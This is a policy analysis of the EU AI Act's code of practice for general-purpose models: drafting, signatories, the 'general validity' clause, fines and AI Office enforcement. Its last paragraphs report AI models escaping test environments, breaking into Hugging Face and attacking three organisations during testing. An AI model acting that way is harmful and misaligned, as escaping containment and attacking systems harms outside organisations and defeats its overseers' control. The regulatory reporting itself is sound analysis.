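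Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl also complained in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access, because they could attend separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Three months later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, recommended the finished code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Civil society groups were stakeholders too, but her wording is unlikely to have reassured the critics.

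Kutterer saw this danger in 2024, when she wrote that the selection and balance of stakeholders would be crucial, especially when the code defined how to measure and evaluate models. She did not say who should choose them or what a fair balance would be. Some separate contact with developers is hard to avoid, since they know things about their models that nobody else does. In the actual process, independent experts wrote the text as the safeguard, which gave companies less control than the paper's term "industry-driven" implies.

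### The code of July 2025

The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. These subjects almost exactly match the three in the joint paper. The match does not show that the paper had any influence, because the drafters had been working in separate groups since 2024 and published their third draft in the same month as the paper. The chapters came out together as one code, so nobody has tested the claim that separate codes would be quicker to agree.

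But companies can sign the chapters separately. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. That was down from 26 at the start of August 2025 and 28 in April 2026, but the best-known companies have stayed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports Meta's view that the code restricts innovation.

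The "compliance flexibility" in the joint paper was meant for companies that needed fewer chapters because they had fewer duties. xAI signed only the safety chapter even though it also has the copyright and transparency duties, a case the paper did not consider. Separate chapters still have some value, because xAI might not have signed the safety chapter either if the code had been all-or-nothing.

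The final code largely leaves out the third function of the living framework, the promises beyond the legal minimum. According to the wording quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the code helps providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This answers the industry objection, at least on paper, and leaves little for a firewall to protect. In one small exception, the transparency chapter encourages companies to consider publishing their model documentation but does not require it. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, considers the lack of a requirement a shortcoming.

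The code's rules on outside assessment are fairly close to what Kutterer and Karathanasis proposed. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires independent evaluators to test them. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Civil society groups therefore got outside testing as the normal rule for the most advanced models, though the second exception could apply often if there are too few evaluators.

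Kutterer does not appear to have commented publicly on the code's final text, so it is unclear whether she thinks it meets her aims. Her hope that a code would adapt quickly is still untested. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, particularly in light of new standards, and the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently. But in September 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 text. So far the code has developed mainly through explanations of its existing contents, such as the October 2026 report on who is responsible for risk inside a company.

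## What did she expect the AI Office to do about companies that do not sign?

Kutterer and Karathanasis expected the AI Office to scrutinize companies that did not sign the code more closely, and they thought the Commission might be able to impose the code on them. They based this second view on a clause in Article 56 that lets the Commission give a code "general validity". They called two readings of the clause defensible but preferred the one that would bind every provider. The text of the Act mostly counts against that reading. The Commission does not appear to have used the clause, and has put pressure on non-signatories by simpler means.

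### From adequacy to general validity

Kutterer and Karathanasis reprint Article 56 in their paper. Under that article, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could adopt common rules. The Act uses the word "may", so the Commission could instead have left companies with the few lines in the law. Kutterer and Karathanasis thought this discretion gave the Commission a good deal of control over how companies comply.

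If the code is adequate, signatories can rely on it to show that they meet their duties, while other companies must show this another way. The Commission may also formally approve the code and give it general validity "within the Union", but does not have to. Common rules and general validity both require an implementing act, a legal measure voted on by a committee of member-state representatives. Kutterer and Karathanasis describe the choice as a policy decision for the AI Office, but the Office cannot extend the code to anyone by itself.

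The Act does not explain what general validity means. The two authors asked the Commission, which told them that it would provide guidance.

### Two readings of general validity

On the narrow reading, general validity means only that every authority in the EU has to recognise the code as a way of complying, and no company has to use it. On the wide reading, the code binds all providers of general-purpose models, including those that refused to sign.

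Suppose the developer of a model with systemic risk wants its own staff to do all the safety testing. Under the narrow reading, it can decline to sign the code and argue that its tests satisfy Article 55. Under the wide reading, it would have to bring in independent evaluators, as the code requires, unless one of the code's exceptions applied.

The wide reading draws on German labour law. A trade union and an employers' association negotiate an agreement for their industry, which at first binds only their own members. The labour ministry can then declare it generally binding, so employers who never joined the association have to pay the same wages and can't undercut the firms that joined. Kutterer probably knew the system first-hand, because in 1999 she worked for one of the building industry's social funds, which collect contributions from non-member firms on this basis.

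Kutterer and Karathanasis feared similar undercutting among AI developers. A "strategic" non-signatory might expect the AI Office to first pursue companies that had broken their promises. If several large developers reasoned this way, those that signed would accept higher standards and also face more scrutiny. Binding every developer would remove the advantage of not signing.

They also argued that if the code had failed, the Commission's common rules would have applied to all providers, so it would be odd if a successful code applied only to the companies that signed it. But they describe common rules as "authoritative guidance", which is less than binding law. If common rules are only guidance, the comparison is a reason to apply the code to more companies, but it does not make the code compulsory for them.

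### The GDPR comparison

Their better argument comes from the GDPR, which also has codes of conduct. An industry writes detailed rules for handling personal data, a data protection authority approves them, and companies that follow them can use this as evidence of compliance. Some codes can also serve as a legal basis for sending data outside the EU. Kutterer and Karathanasis considered the GDPR codes a closer precedent for the AI code than the disinformation code, and the closest overall, because they link voluntary commitments to a regulator. They also thought the GDPR's general validity clause, in Article 40, was probably the model for the AI Act's. Nobody had used the GDPR clause when they wrote.

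Independent national authorities enforce the GDPR, so the clause is needed there to make a code approved in, say, Belgium count in Poland too. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not have this problem, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them. A national regulator might still look at the code when it checks a high-risk system built on one of these models, but the authors thought the finding that the code was adequate would probably be enough even then. A clause that only extended recognition across borders would therefore have almost no effect, which they found "logically inconsistent" with the rest of the system.

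This is a real difficulty for the narrow reading. But if lawmakers copied the clause from the GDPR, as the authors suspect, it is natural to assume that it kept its old meaning. Lawmakers may not have noticed that it now had little effect.

Central enforcement also changes the risk for companies that do not sign. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that a central enforcer avoids the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR, where some of the 27 national authorities lacked resources or applied the law inconsistently. But that enforcer, the Commission, also runs the EU's trade and industrial policy, whereas data protection authorities are independent by law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible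 economic and geopolitical downsides.

### Can a voluntary code bind a company that refused it?

Under the Act as it stands, a company can probably stay outside a code even after the Commission has given the code general validity. Article 53(4) lets providers "who do not adhere to an approved code of practice" demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and Article 56 uses "approve" for the step that confers general validity. Someone defending the wide reading could reply that "approved" in Article 53 only means "judged adequate". But recital 117 also allows alternative means for providers that "choose not to rely on" codes or standards. Kutterer and Karathanasis reprint both passages without addressing this objection.

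The German comparison has a similar weakness. Germany's law on collective agreements expressly states that a declared agreement covers employers and workers whom it did not bind before. The AI Act has no such provision, and an implementing act can specify how to carry out a legal duty but cannot create a new one. If the Commission tried to bind Meta, the best-known company to refuse the code, Meta could challenge every measure that went beyond Articles 53 and 55.

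There can be more than one way to meet a duty, so a company forced to follow the code would lose a choice that the Act gives it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a client briefing, similarly argues that holding non-signatories to the code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. The Commission could answer that the final code, by its own terms, creates no new obligations, so binding everyone to it would add nothing to the law, but that would only slightly weaken the objection.

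### What a signature does to a fine

Signatories have a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the AI Office can still find that argument insufficient, because Article 53(4) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

Fines are more complicated. Under Article 101, the ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For two invented companies, this gives:

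- Turnover of €400 million: 3% is €12 million, so the ceiling is €15 million.
- Turnover of €50 billion: 3% is €1.5 billion, so the ceiling is €1.5 billion.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the ceiling is as a share of turnover. At a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%. For large companies, the ceiling is lower than under the EU's other digital laws. Christoph gives maximums of 4% of turnover for the GDPR and 6% for the DSA.

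The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, fails to comply with a request for information, ignores a measure the Commission has ordered or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Christoph mentions a lower ceiling, of 1% or €7.5 million, for failing to provide information or access. That appears to be a mistake, since Article 101 sets one ceiling for all of these violations, as Kutterer and Karathanasis say.

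The Commission must take into account the commitments a company has made in a code when it sets a fine. Kutterer and Karathanasis, like Latham & Watkins, treat this as a possible reason for a lower fine, but they also warn that signatories "may face additional financial penalties" for breaking their commitments. Article 101 does not specify whether commitments should raise or lower a fine, so a company might pay less if it tried hard to keep them, or more if it signed and then ignored them.

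Breaking the code is not itself an offence. The Commission cannot fine a signatory under Article 101 if it misses a commitment but meets the underlying legal duty in another way. A missed commitment can at most raise a fine for another offence towards the maximum, which is the same for companies that never signed.

### How the Commission has treated non-signatories

CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the code was adequate. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the AI Board was to give a separate assessment. Latham & Watkins report that the Board endorsed the code the same day. This made common rules unnecessary one day before the Commission could have started to adopt them.

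The same law firm wrote that this endorsement gave the code general validity. That seems wrong, because Article 56(6) requires an implementing act for general validity, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one.

The AI Office has used a softer method. According to the European Commission's answers on signing the code, companies that do not sign must report what they have done to comply and explain why it is enough. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the code. These companies may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about them. For companies that do sign, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code.

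So Meta can refuse to sign the code, but the Commission may well still expect it to compare its own measures with the code. This achieves part of what the wide reading would have achieved, without a vote of the member states or a court case. It also addresses, at least in theory, the fear that signatories would get the most scrutiny. But a gap between a company's measures and the code does not prove that the company has broken the law, and the AI Office would still have to show that the company's measures were inadequate.

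### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had formal powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Companies can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding, much as it does in competition cases. However, WSGR Data Advisor notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a year after those powers began.

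The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change these powers or dates. Its delays concern high-risk systems, but it also seems to have given the AI Office more to do. According to Christoph, the text under negotiation in May 2026 made the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* indicates that the Commission has since drafted a procedure for such cases, which suggests that this part stayed in the final text.

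This would matter for Meta, which puts its own models into its own platforms. The AI Office would supervise both, whether or not Meta signs the code. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the October draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to ten years in total. Kutterer does not seem to have commented publicly on the Omnibus or on the AI Office's enforcement.

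The AI Office prefers to start with talks. Since 2025 it has held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. WSGR Data Advisor reports that these may intensify, with formal powers reserved for concerns they do not resolve. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. Since then the Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, which give it some information that does not come from the developers.

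The AI Office has few resources for this job. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to Uuk's newsletter. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Staffing matters for dealing with strategic non-signatories because a company that refuses the code creates more work for the regulator. The Office has to understand a set of measures that nobody else uses, and its threat of extra requests is less effective if it lacks the capacity to read the answers.

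Signatories need checking too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Kutterer had conceded the same weakness when she noted that signatories report on themselves.

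The first formal requests for information, in late August, covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. That is more than the number of signatories, so some requests must have gone to companies that had not signed the code. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary dialogues or had not published a summary of their training data.

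But the case that has gone furthest concerns two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since.

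Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This pace is not obviously slow. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first DSA case, against X, within months of the DSA's duties taking effect, and that none of its early DSA cases led to a fine in the first year.

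An investigation would face a legal problem because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, making the code binding on every developer through general validity would not help, because an implementing act cannot extend the law to models that the Act leaves out.
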